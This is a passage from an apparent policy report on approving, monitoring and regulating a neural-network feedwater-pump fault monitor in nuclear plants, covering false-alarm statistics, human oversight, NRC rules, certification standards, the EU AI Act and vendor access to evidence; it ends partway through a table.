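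The number of false alarms grows with the amount of equipment. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one place, according to NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026). With just one such check on each unit, staff there would receive 13 false alarms a day.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 1,900 years. Real errors often have causes that last for minutes, such as a loose wire, so the improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for three alarms would also delay every real warning by two minutes.

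Raising the threshold can also reduce false alarms. Villarreal and colleagues first set their alarm at the largest error in the training data. With 14,878 training samples, a new normal reading has roughly a one in 14,879 chance of exceeding that maximum. At one check a second, this would cause about six false alarms a day. The researchers found the setting too sensitive and doubled the threshold.

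With the higher threshold, the detector found the fault in all 27 test simulations. It took 7.4 seconds on average, and more than 42 seconds in the slowest 5 percent. But raising the threshold makes smaller faults easier to miss, because they produce smaller errors. No threshold would have let the detector distinguish a leaking heat-exchanger tube from normal operation, because the seven readings did not reflect the leak. The simulated faults also began instantly, whereas most bearings wear out gradually.

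The vendor Curtiss-Wright told the NRC meeting that bad or unreliable instruments cause most of the alarms from its software. These alarms are useful to the technicians who repair instruments, but the operator should count them separately from pump faults and model errors. Counting them as successes would make the pump network seem better at finding damaged bearings than it is.

### Measuring performance when real failures are rare

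Operators can estimate the rate of false warnings fairly quickly, but the rate of missed faults takes much longer. Suppose a network originally missed 10 percent of bearing faults, and drift has raised this to 30 percent. Several plants pool their records, collect twelve faults in a year, and investigate the network if it missed four or more. If the miss rate were still 10 percent, they would investigate in about 3 percent of years. At 30 percent, they would still fail to investigate about half the time. A single plant with one fault every two years would learn almost nothing about the miss rate from its own records.

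Performance is easier to measure for common faults. The vendor Metroscope reports in slides, which the NRC published with those of Iyengar, that plants have an average of five faults a month that reduce their output. In one example, three steam drain valves stayed open after start-up and reduced the plant's output by 6 megawatts. At that rate, a plant could collect in a year the 59 faults needed to show a miss rate below 5 percent. This method does not work for the pump network because bearings rarely fail.

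Maintenance can hide errors too. If staff replace a bearing after a warning, they can check it for damage but cannot know when it would have failed. If there was no warning, they may not open the pump. An operator could inspect a random sample of pumps without warnings, but finding no damage in a sample of 20 would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 14 percent of such pumps are damaged.

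The business case for condition monitoring makes this problem worse. Argonne National Laboratory, which worked with a nuclear utility on feedwater-pump monitoring, found that plants had been overhauling pumps that were still serviceable. The utility wanted to overhaul pumps only when necessary. This saves money, but each skipped overhaul is a lost chance to find out whether the network missed a fault. One compromise would be to keep a few scheduled overhauls and choose the pumps for them without looking at the network's scores.

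The operator can also replay recorded faults through a copy of the network every week. This would reveal a corrupted file or a wrong setting, but not drift in meaning, because the recordings were made under earlier operating conditions.

### People supervising reliable automation

Adelard describe three levels of human oversight. With a "human in command", the AI acts only on request. A "human in the loop" approves all decisions or just the most important ones, and a "human on the loop" supervises the AI and intervenes when necessary. Adelard consider a human in the loop the most realistic level for nuclear power. The version of the pump network that only gives warnings fits this level, but staff could only supervise the version that trips pumps.

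Supervision is difficult partly because reliable equipment gives people little to do. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research in which people were less likely to detect a signal when signals were rarer and the watch was longer. People also check automation less as it fails less often, which psychologists call complacency. The problem is worst when the system fails to give a warning, because nothing prompts staff to look. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that people who trust an AI system to find hazards are poorly placed to notice one it misses.

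Recent experiments with AI that writes software show similar behaviour. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were confident in its work despite missing hidden defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants checked later tasks more carefully after a visible failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. They also checked less when short of time or when the code was too long to inspect easily.

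People may not adjust to drift either. In a 2025 experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants' performance rose and fell with the reliability of an automated aid, but their trust did not, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance. Control-room staff would have even less information, because they may wait months to learn whether a warning was correct.

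An unreliable aid can be worse than none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research that puts the threshold at about 70 to 75 percent reliability. That range comes from other tasks, so an operator should not adopt it as a limit for a pump, but the finding is a reason to withdraw a degraded network instead of assuming it is harmless to leave on.

Staff can also lose skills they rarely use. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green warn that long quiet periods can end in sudden spikes of work, when staff have to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly. They say this already happens in today's plants, and they recommend regular training and realistic simulation. *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish nuclear regulator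 SSM, finds no reliable operating data yet to support the argument, often made by vendors of small reactors, that automation will allow plants to employ fewer operators.

Short response times make supervision harder still. In driving simulators, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* gave drivers 5 seconds' notice before a critical event, and *Highly automated driving* gave drivers 8 seconds to retake control. The first study cites evidence that 5 seconds is enough to begin a response. Beginning a response, such as pressing a button, takes less time than understanding what has gone wrong. In the 03:12 example, staff took 24 seconds to acknowledge the warning and more than seven minutes to slow the pump. They could not reliably stop a false trip that takes effect within a second, so the version that trips pumps needs automatic limits.

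Little of this evidence comes from working control-room staff. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* used 23 male students, explaining that licensed nuclear operators are hard to recruit for experiments. Professionals have more training and follow strict procedures, so they may do better than the participants in these studies. They also supervise for years, so complacency has more time to develop.

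### The NRC's graded approach

The February 2026 NRC report suggests matching scrutiny to four factors and calls this method a "risk-informed graded approach". The table below applies the factors, as Iyengar lists them, to the two versions of the pump network.

The approach uses four existing NRC categories to rate the equipment's risk significance. RISC-1 equipment is safety-related and significant to safety in the plant's risk assessment. RISC-2 is significant but not safety-related, RISC-3 is safety-related but of low significance, and RISC-4 is neither. A monitoring failure can be a malfunction or can lead to an incorrect action.

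| Factor | Pump network that only warns | Pump network that trips the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Risk significance of the equipment | RISC-2 or RISC-4, depending on the plant's risk assessment | The same |
| Function | Diagnostic | Diagnostic, with automatic action |
| Significance of a failure | Low while staff keep up their own inspections | Higher, because a false trip cuts the flow to the steam generators |
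| Maturity | Novel: a neural network reading 200 channels | Novel, with less experience of automatic action |

The warning-only version would need moderate scrutiny at most while it supplements existing inspections. If the operator later cuts those inspections, it should repeat the assessment, even if the software hasn't changed. The version that trips pumps is harder to classify because the approach covers monitoring that describes, diagnoses or predicts, but has no category for monitoring that acts. Calling this version "diagnostic" therefore understates the scrutiny it needs.

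These factors help a regulator decide how closely to examine a monitor, but they do not require anyone to submit one for review. According to the NRC meeting summary, participants discussed what authority the agency has over condition monitoring of equipment that is not safety-related. The NRC said it was preparing for applications that use condition monitoring to meet regulatory requirements, particularly for the periodic testing of pumps and valves.

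The NRC's maintenance rule, which Godbole and colleagues describe, probably applies to the pump network. It requires operators to monitor the performance or condition of specified equipment, including some that is not safety-related. The rule covers equipment whose failure could cause a reactor trip, as the loss of a main feedwater pump could. An operator that used the network to comply would have to be able to defend the network's results to an inspector.

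### What should follow a warning

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. In slides published with Iyengar's, Curtiss-Wright lists poor communication and a lack of follow-up among the problems it encounters in plants. Metroscope says in its slides that engineers often judge an alert's severity from experience and that the resulting decisions are hard to audit.

One of Curtiss-Wright's cases shows why staff should check equipment in person. The company's software flagged a rise of about 20°F in bearing oil temperature. The plant's control system showed an oil pump running, but staff who went to look found it had stopped. It had tripped shortly after starting, without an alarm. They started the other pump and the temperature fell. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) notes that nuclear staff do not normally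 rely on a single source of data for a decision.

The operator should agree on rules for responding to warnings about the pump and to evidence that the network itself has become unreliable. It should do this before installation, when nobody is under pressure to keep the plant running. The following thresholds are examples for the warning-only version.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Fault score reaches 0.80 | A technician measures the vibration with a handheld meter within 15 minutes |
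| The meter confirms the vibration | Staff slow the pump or switch to the spare, and maintenance staff inspect the bearing |
| The daily drift average passes its limit three times in a week | Engineers check the sensors and compare current conditions with the training data |
| Inspectors confirm 33 or fewer of the last 50 warnings | The operator withdraws the network until engineers find the cause |
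| The network misses a fault | Engineers replay the readings and check other pumps for similar damage |

One missed fault would not disprove a claimed miss rate of 10 percent, so the operator need not always withdraw the network after one. But if the replay shows that the network cannot recognise a common type of damage, the operator should withdraw it without waiting for more failures.

When the operator withdraws the network, it has to restore the inspections that the network replaced. It could practise this by switching the network off for a week each year and having staff diagnose the pumps themselves. The exercise would preserve their skills and show whether the plant still has enough people to do the work.

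The operator should report missed faults and false warnings to the vendor even when the law does not require it, and the vendor should inform every plant that uses the same version, since the same weakness probably affects them all. A monthly report could give the number of warnings, how many inspectors confirmed, how many came from bad instruments, and any faults the network missed. It should also state how many pumps inspectors opened, because "no missed faults" means little if nobody looked for them. If the vendor retrains the network in response, the new version needs its own approval, and the operator has to measure its normal behaviour again before testing for drift.

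## Certification and licensing

A vendor that offers the pump monitor to a plant will probably have certificates, some covering the product and others the company that made it. Neither kind permits an operator to use the monitor at a particular plant, because that permission depends on the plant's licence and the safety case behind it.

### Four kinds of approval

A certification body, usually a private company, issues a product certificate after examining one version of a product against a named standard. For the pump monitor, the certificate might cover version 4.2 of the network, running on a specified computer, at 80 to 100 percent power.

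A management-system certificate covers how a company works. ISO 9001 is the general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the one for managing AI. Auditors who certify the vendor under ISO/IEC 42001 check that it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems, but they do not have to run the network.

In type approval, a public authority approves a design once, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of units that match it. Cars in Europe need type approval, and new aircraft designs need a similar approval. The nearest equivalent in American nuclear law is design certification, in which the NRC approves a standard reactor design that several plants can use.

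| Approval | Who grants it | What it covers | What it leaves open about the pump monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificate | Certification body | One version, under stated conditions | Whether the network works on this plant's pumps |
| Management-system certificate | Certification body | The vendor's procedures | Whether the procedures produced a good network |
| Type approval | Public authority | A design and every unit that matches it | Whether the plant uses the unit as the authority assumed |
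| Plant licence | Nuclear regulator | One plant, run by one operator | Whether later changes still fit the safety case |

Even if the monitor has a sound product certificate and a sound management-system certificate, it could still be unsafe to rely on at this plant. Suppose the certification body tested the network on 44 bearing faults and it detected them all, but every fault came from a pump with roller bearings, while this plant's pumps have sleeve bearings. The plant also passes through 62 percent power on its way up, an electrician may have swapped two vibration channels, and the operator plans to inspect the pumps less often.

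A product certificate can still spare the operator from repeating competent tests of whether the computer withstands heat, vibration and electrical interference. Since 2022, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has let operators use IEC 61508 certificates as part of the evidence that a commercial digital device is dependable enough for safety-related use. Operators must still show that the device suits its function in the plant.

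### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It grades those functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails on between one in 10 and one in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which allows failure on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 demands. For functions that act continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

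The SIL applies to a whole function, from the sensor to the device that acts. Suppose a function trips a circuit breaker when a bearing starts to fail. If the sensors fail on 0.2 percent of demands, the conventional trip logic on 0.1 percent and the breaker on 0.4 percent, the total is about 0.7 percent, which is within SIL 2. If the vendor replaces the logic with a network that misses 5 percent of faults, the total rises to about 5.6 percent and the function drops to SIL 1. It would do so even if the sensors and breaker never failed.

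These calculations suit hardware, which fails at random as it ages. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 grades it mainly by how engineers developed it. For each level, the standard recommends or discourages techniques such as formal specification or certain kinds of testing. The 2010 edition lists AI as "not recommended" for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers only this use of AI, and the edition has no set of techniques for software that learned its behaviour from data.

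Adelard suggests grading AI partly by whether anyone would notice a failure. A failure with a minor effect on safety functions carries low risk if ordinary monitors or staff can easily detect it, and medium risk otherwise. This suits the pump monitor, because staff will notice within seconds if the network stops a healthy pump, but a missed fault looks the same as normal operation. Adelard deliberately leaves out how often failures occur.

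### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, was the first international document on AI and functional safety. It classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level depends on whether the AI makes decisions within a safety function, helps engineers develop one, affects one indirectly, or has no effect on one because other equipment isolates it. The technology class depends on whether existing safety standards can deal with the AI, as they can for Class I. Existing standards cannot fully deal with Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and other methods to achieve them. No such methods are known for Class III.

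The version of the monitor that trips pumps would be at the highest usage level if its trip counted as a safety function. The warning-only version would probably have an indirect effect. The network might be in Class II if the vendor could find suitable methods for each property, such as a conventional limiter to contain wrong outputs. But TR 5469, as a technical report, contains no requirements, so a certification body cannot certify a product against it.

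ISO and IEC plan to follow their technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, with TS 22440, whose three parts will cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. TS 22440 was still in draft in 2025. Adelard judged in March 2026 that AI standards were not yet mature enough to be a solid foundation for assessing AI in nuclear plants.

Road vehicles have a more complete document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements one standard for faults in a car's electronics and another for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The Tempe crash largely fits the second category, since the sensors worked but the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. The manufacturer must derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's and define the conditions in which the AI must work. It must also specify, collect, label and check the training data as carefully as other engineers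 treat a design, and build an argument that the result is safe enough. The document is a "publicly available specification", a provisional form that ISO must renew, replace or withdraw after three years. At the end of 2026 it is still in its first term.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. Because engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training process and the model's performance on new inputs. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these general provisions to particular areas of aviation.

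A pump-monitor vendor could therefore use methods from all these documents, but the strongest certificate it could get in 2026 would mostly cover the conventional hardware and software around the neural network.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a provider to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. This is called conformity assessment. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part.

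Under the EU AI Act, providers of AI safety components for critical infrastructure assess their own systems, with no outside body involved. Article 43 assigns all the uses in Annex III, apart from biometric ones, to this procedure, which it calls "internal control". The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system and will monitor it as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system with a national authority. It must keep the documentation for ten years. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these uses.

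If Annex III covers the version of the monitor that trips pumps, its vendor could declare the product compliant without an outside assessment. An authority that has a reason to investigate can demand the documentation afterwards.

The answer may change if the vendor builds the same network into a pump and sells them as one machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a notified body for machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A vendor could argue that a network with fixed weights does not evolve, while an authority could reply that it evolved during training. It would be odd if the amount of outside checking depended on whether the network was supplied inside the pump or separately, since a false trip would have the same effect on the plant.

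The CE mark gives the vendor access to the European market, but the nuclear regulator still has to decide whether the operator's safety case is good enough.

### The NRC's search for gaps in its own rules

In June 2023 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a study of whether its existing rules would work for AI. The Southwest Research Institute examined the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. According to the NRC, the October 2024 report found the framework "generally sufficient", though some areas might need clarification or more guidance.

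The institute asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, and whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it and gave adequate guidance for evaluating AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides had possible gaps in eight categories: manual actions, special computations, testing before start-up, control-room habitability, periodic testing and monitoring, safety-related software, radiation-safety work, and training and human factors.

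The gap on manual actions arises because many guides imply that a person will do a task. For example, a guide might call for a technician to compare two flow readings every shift. If a neural network compares them ten times a second and nobody checks them, it is unclear whether the plant has followed the guide. Most of the regulations require only that the action be completed, by a person or a machine, so the NRC could resolve many of these conflicts by changing the guides.

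Periodic testing and monitoring has the most guides of any category. The problem is similar, but replacing a test with continuous monitoring can also lose information. A quarterly test of a standby pump shows that it starts. The network can read that pump's sensors all year, but the readings don't show whether it would start, because the pump is not running.

For safety-related software, the institute considered the existing guides adequate for AI but thought they might need supplements. These could cover whether the training data are sufficient and represent the full range of plant conditions. A fail-safe design would also need to detect inputs very different from the training data, identify anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading. The institute's assessment seems too favourable, because the guides depend heavily on checking software against its specification and a neural network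 has no complete specification.

The institute was more critical of the guides on special computations, which it found generally insufficient for evaluating AI. It also found that the regulations themselves limit AI in two areas, emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal, because they call for models based on physics.

"Generally sufficient" therefore means mainly that the rules allow for AI, and NRC reviewers may still have no agreed way to judge a neural network.

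A working group at the agency then compared nine options for responding, as Dennis (2025) reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. It preferred five forms of guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all AI. The less desirable options were revising existing guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards, changing nothing, and writing new regulations. The group recommended starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring, and choosing the form of guidance that suits each subject area.

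This would put products like the pump monitor among the first to be considered. According to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the first result was to be a research letter on the tabletop exercise, and a draft was on the agenda of a March 2026 symposium. The NRC's overview of its AI work, updated in November 2026, still mentions no finished guide for evaluating an AI component. Dennis notes that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the evaluator can easily tell whether an application is complete.

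### What an approval is worth after retraining

A product certificate for version 4.2 of a fault-detection network provides little evidence of how version 4.3 performs. Suppose version 4.2 caught 90 of 100 recorded faults and version 4.3, which has been retrained, catches 94. The new version might catch eight faults that the old one missed and miss four that the old one caught. If those four all involve a loss of lubrication, a plant with a history of lubrication problems would be worse off despite the higher total. The vendor's management-system certificate would remain valid because it never depended on how either version performed.

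One solution is to keep the model unchanged for as long as the plant uses it. An auditor can then confirm with a single hash that the approved version is still running. But the model also keeps its known weaknesses, and it becomes less accurate if the plant changes.

A regulator can also approve every version separately. This gives it the most control, but evidence about each version accumulates slowly. Suppose the vendor retrained the network every year and tested it only on the twelve bearing faults that several plants had collected in that time. Even if the network detected all twelve, the regulator could conclude with 99 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than 32 percent of such faults.

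The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a third approach. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended modifications and the protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control those risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. Any other significant change needs the usual review.

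A plan for the pump monitor could allow retraining on new recordings from the same model of pump. It would exclude new sensors, operation at lower power and any change from warning to tripping. Before release, the new version would have to catch every fault that the original version caught in a secret test set, and give no more false warnings than the original on a year of recorded data. It would then run beside the old version for three months with its warnings hidden from staff. The plan would also need to limit how many times the vendor could retry after failing.

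The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified in its first conformity assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require another assessment. However, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a safety component in critical infrastructure would in effect approve its own.

For the warning-only monitor, a plan approved by someone outside the vendor seems the best of the three. Staff keep up their inspections, so a poor update would do limited harm before somebody noticed it. The version that trips pumps should stay fixed between full reviews, because a bad update could stop several pumps before anyone could restore the old version. The NRC may eventually borrow from medicine too. In *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, Lamb mentions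 the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible sources of insight for the NRC's future work.

### When an American plant can make a change without asking

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of an American nuclear plant can change the plant as described in its safety analysis report without getting a licence amendment approved first, if the change does not alter the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria.

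One criterion in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, is "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already evaluated in the report. Another applies the same limit to malfunctions of equipment important to safety. Others cover new types of accident, malfunctions with a different result, and departures from the report's calculation methods.

The warning-only monitor would probably pass, since it reads existing sensors and does not control the pump. Cutting inspections because of the monitor would be a separate change that the operator would also have to evaluate.

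The version that trips pumps is harder to justify. Industry guidance generally treats an increase of up to 10 percent in an accident's frequency as minimal. Suppose the plant already loses feedwater flow through a pump trip once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. The network could then add at most 0.02 false trips a year, or one in 50 years. Showing this from operating experience at 95 percent confidence would take about 150 plant-years without a false trip.

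Engineers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. After the NRC revised the rule in 2000, EPRI acknowledged in an industry guideline that there was no agreed method for determining how likely software was to malfunction. The NRC later accepted "qualitative assessments" for some digital changes to safety-related systems, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*. In these assessments, the operator argues that a malfunction is sufficiently unlikely, based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience.

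Evidence from design, development process and operating experience is all weaker for a neural network. The network's design does not show how it will behave, a careful process can still produce a poor model, and the operating experience comes from earlier versions. Under separate industry guidance on digital changes, published by the NRC, operators should also consider whether one software error could disable several devices, as it could if every main feedwater pump used the same network.

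The operator carries out the test itself. According to inspection guidance from the NRC (2001), the operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why a change did not need prior approval, and send the regulator brief summaries at least every 24 months. So a retrained network could run for almost two years before the regulator saw a short description of it. Small changes can also add up, because the operator compares each one with the safety analysis report as last updated. Seven successive 10 percent increases in the frequency of an accident would nearly double it.

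In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let operators use their plant-wide risk calculations in these evaluations. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that an operator could use the estimated frequency of core damage, together with defence in depth and safety margins, to show that an increase is minimal. This could make the test more sensible for the pump monitor, since it would account for the emergency pumps. But an operator that assumed the network missed every fault would still need good evidence about false trips.

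The proposal would also let operators change some analysis methods without prior approval if they followed an NRC-approved programme for verifying models and quantifying their uncertainty. The NRC would review the programme instead of each model, which would save much work for models based on well-understood physics. If an operator used such a programme for neural networks, the approval would be more like a management-system certificate and would have the same weakness.

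### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

A technology-neutral rule states what equipment must achieve, but not how. Supporters think such rules already cover AI. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI in a plant has to run on a digital platform, so it must meet the existing requirements for instrumentation and control systems. How strict these requirements are depends on what the AI does and how important the equipment is. They favour filling gaps with guidance rather than new regulations, which could add uncertainty and discourage development.

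Good practical reasons support this view. A pump that stops at the wrong moment is equally dangerous whether a neural network or a faulty relay stopped it. Rules about a particular technology also become outdated, and rules specific to AI need a definition that vendors could try to evade by relabelling their products.

The opposing view is that the old rules rest on unstated assumptions that don't hold for AI. Steve Saunders, a communications analyst, argues in Fierce Network that the NRC made a "category error" by treating AI as just another software component, since it learns, changes and fails differently. In an earlier Fierce Network article, *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, he complained that the United States lacked AI-specific nuclear rules while four reactors were already using AI.

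Saunders overstates the contrast with other countries, because the British and Canadian regulators joined the NRC in recommending existing engineering principles as a starting point for AI. His word "unregulated" is also too strong, because an operator remains responsible for its plant's safety whatever software it buys. One of his four examples belongs to Purdue University, which runs a small research reactor.

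His central point is better than his examples. Some established checks, such as running every line of code, become easy to pass when applied to a neural network, so a neutral rule can produce plenty of evidence that gives no real assurance. Matt Dennis of the NRC made a milder version of this point in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He called federal regulations "fairly flexible enough" for AI but said verifying its explainability and interpretability was more nuanced.

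The existing rules seem adequate on what an operator must show, but poor on how to show it for a neural network. Neither new regulations nor leaving the rules unchanged would solve that problem, because neither provides a method for measuring a network's failure probability. The NRC's working group took a similar view, ranking both options below new guidance. Whether that guidance appears, and whether reviewers can apply it well, depends on the regulator's staff.

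### Faster licensing and a smaller regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is changing its rules quickly. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the regulations have not kept pace with new technologies or the country's energy needs. Applicants often need exemptions from rules written for older designs, and Nieh calls these exemptions inefficient and unpredictable. The agency also cites the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where it had to approve some design changes that may not have mattered to safety.

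Reformers can point to faster decisions by the NRC, which issued TerraPower's construction permit months ahead of schedule and renewed the licence of the H.B. Robinson plant in under 12 months, its fastest renewal yet, according to Whitehouse (2026), in *Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse*. Delay can also do harm, since a plant that waits years for permission to install a better monitor has to run without it. However, speed alone does not show whether the reviews were careless or thorough.

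The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published the most detailed criticism, *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), in November 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pressuring regulators to weaken established safety practices. They object to abandoning long-standing radiation standards without tested replacements and to reducing regulators' independence. They also warn that AI companies may create conflicts of interest by investing in their own nuclear suppliers.

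Guerra and Khlaaf's other main criticism is of the use of language models to write licensing documents. Supporters say engineers can draft documents faster this way and then review them. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the purpose of licensing is to reason about the plant, explore alternative designs and explain why it is safe, and that generating the text does not achieve this. The same objection would apply to the pump monitor's safety case. An engineer who has to explain why the network is safe at 62 percent power may discover that nobody tested it there, whereas a language model could write a fluent paragraph that hides the gap. A careful reviewer could still catch the gap, so the argument is strongest when the reviewer is short of time.

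Some of what they feared has since moved forward. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing from its regulations the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable." Officials say the principle has led to excessive caution at very low doses and that the existing dose limits would remain.

In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors use evidence from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reports that the NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. For an AI component, the NRC would need to check whether data from a small demonstration reactor are representative of the commercial plant.

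In November the NRC announced a rule that narrows the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The NRC's chairman says the rule directs the committee's expertise to where it matters most, and the committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The first neural network in a protection system would surely count as novel. A retrained version of that network in the fifth plant of the same design might not, even though it could behave differently from the original.

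The NRC is also shrinking. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* reports that the agency requested $892.3 million and 2,606 full-time positions for the 2027 financial year, about 8 percent less money and 7 percent fewer positions than in 2026. Congress will set the final budget. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many subject experts, and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

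The NRC expects new laws and simpler procedures to reduce the work that each application takes. They may do so for routine renewals, but reviewing an AI component takes a specialist who can tell whether a vendor's test data leaked into its training data. The American Nuclear Society says that part of the 8.3 percent cut to the reactor safety budget comes from doing less reactor research. The NRC's research office is responsible for both the tabletop exercise and the planned framework for evaluating machine learning.

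## Proprietary vendor systems and access to evidence

The vendor of the feedwater-pump monitor owns most of the evidence about it, including the training records, the test results and often the software that decodes the log. The operator is still accountable to the regulator for the monitor. If the vendor withholds any of this evidence, nobody outside the company will be able to check some of the claims about the monitor.

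### What a vendor can hold back

| Withheld item | Claim that an outsider can no longer check |
|---|---|
| Source code | The software handles a failed sensor as the manual describes and has no hidden functions |
| Weights | No small change to a healthy set of readings can cause a false trip |
| Training data | The network learned from faults in several pumps, at all power levels |
| Test results | The vendor did not submit the luckiest of 20 versions |
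| Failure reports from other plants | The network has never missed this kind of fault before |
| Log format and decoding tools | The network received correct readings at 03:12 |

The operator can work around some of these gaps. If the vendor won't share its test results, the operator can collect data on 44 bearing faults from other plants and run its own test. But without the training data, the operator would not know which conditions the vendor left out, so it would not know where to expect errors.

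Failure reports are hard to replace because so few failures occur at any one plant. Suppose 40 plants use the monitor, each has a bearing fault every two years, and the network misses one fault in five. The vendor could hear of about four missed faults a year, while a single plant would average one every ten years.

A complete log can be useless without the software to decode it. Even if the operator has all the data, and hashes to show that nobody has altered it, they may still depend on the vendor to interpret it.

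### Why vendors keep evidence to themselves

A trained network is easy to copy, so anyone with the pump monitor's weights and software could run it without paying. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The vendor may also have no right to share the training data, since the recordings of failing bearings came from other customers' plants.

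Vendors also withhold model weights for security reasons, because an attacker who had them could calculate which small changes to the readings would suppress a warning. Case Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, warn that poorly secured data can give attackers a route into nuclear facilities, including through suppliers. Vendors worry about liability too, because a frank report of a missed fault can later be used as evidence against the company that wrote it.

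Finally, the nuclear industry is a small customer with little leverage over manufacturers, as Guerra, Butler and colleagues found when they compared several industries in *Use and licensing of COTS digital devices in safety critical industries* (2019). If answering an assessor's questions took a vendor's engineers 400 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost the vendor $60,000. If the plant wanted only twelve sensors that earn the vendor $500 each, the sale would bring in $6,000, and the vendor would lose $54,000 by cooperating.

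Trade secrets and security are good reasons to control who sees the evidence and where, but not to withhold it from all outsiders. Cost is a harder problem because a vendor has little reason to do $60,000 of work for a $6,000 profit, even with a confidentiality agreement. Operators can pay for the vendor's time or share one assessment among several plants.

### Smart devices in British plants

Nuclear operators faced this problem long before neural networks, when they began buying smart devices, which are instruments and controllers containing software the buyer did not write. According to IAEA's *Safe Use of Smart Devices in Systems Important to Safety*, plants buy them because manufacturers have stopped making many analogue devices and the nuclear market is too small to support special replacements. The sensors and relays they buy instead were designed for other industries, and some have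 undocumented features.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) acknowledges that much of the evidence about commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) devices is the manufacturer's commercially sensitive property. It still expects the operator's assessors to see that evidence, often under a non-disclosure agreement (Parkes, 2022, *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*). Under the two-part British approach, the assessors need the evidence to judge how well the supplier made the device and to plan independent checks. The evidence they need depends on the safety class.

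| Class | Evidence of good production | Source-code analysis | If the code is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
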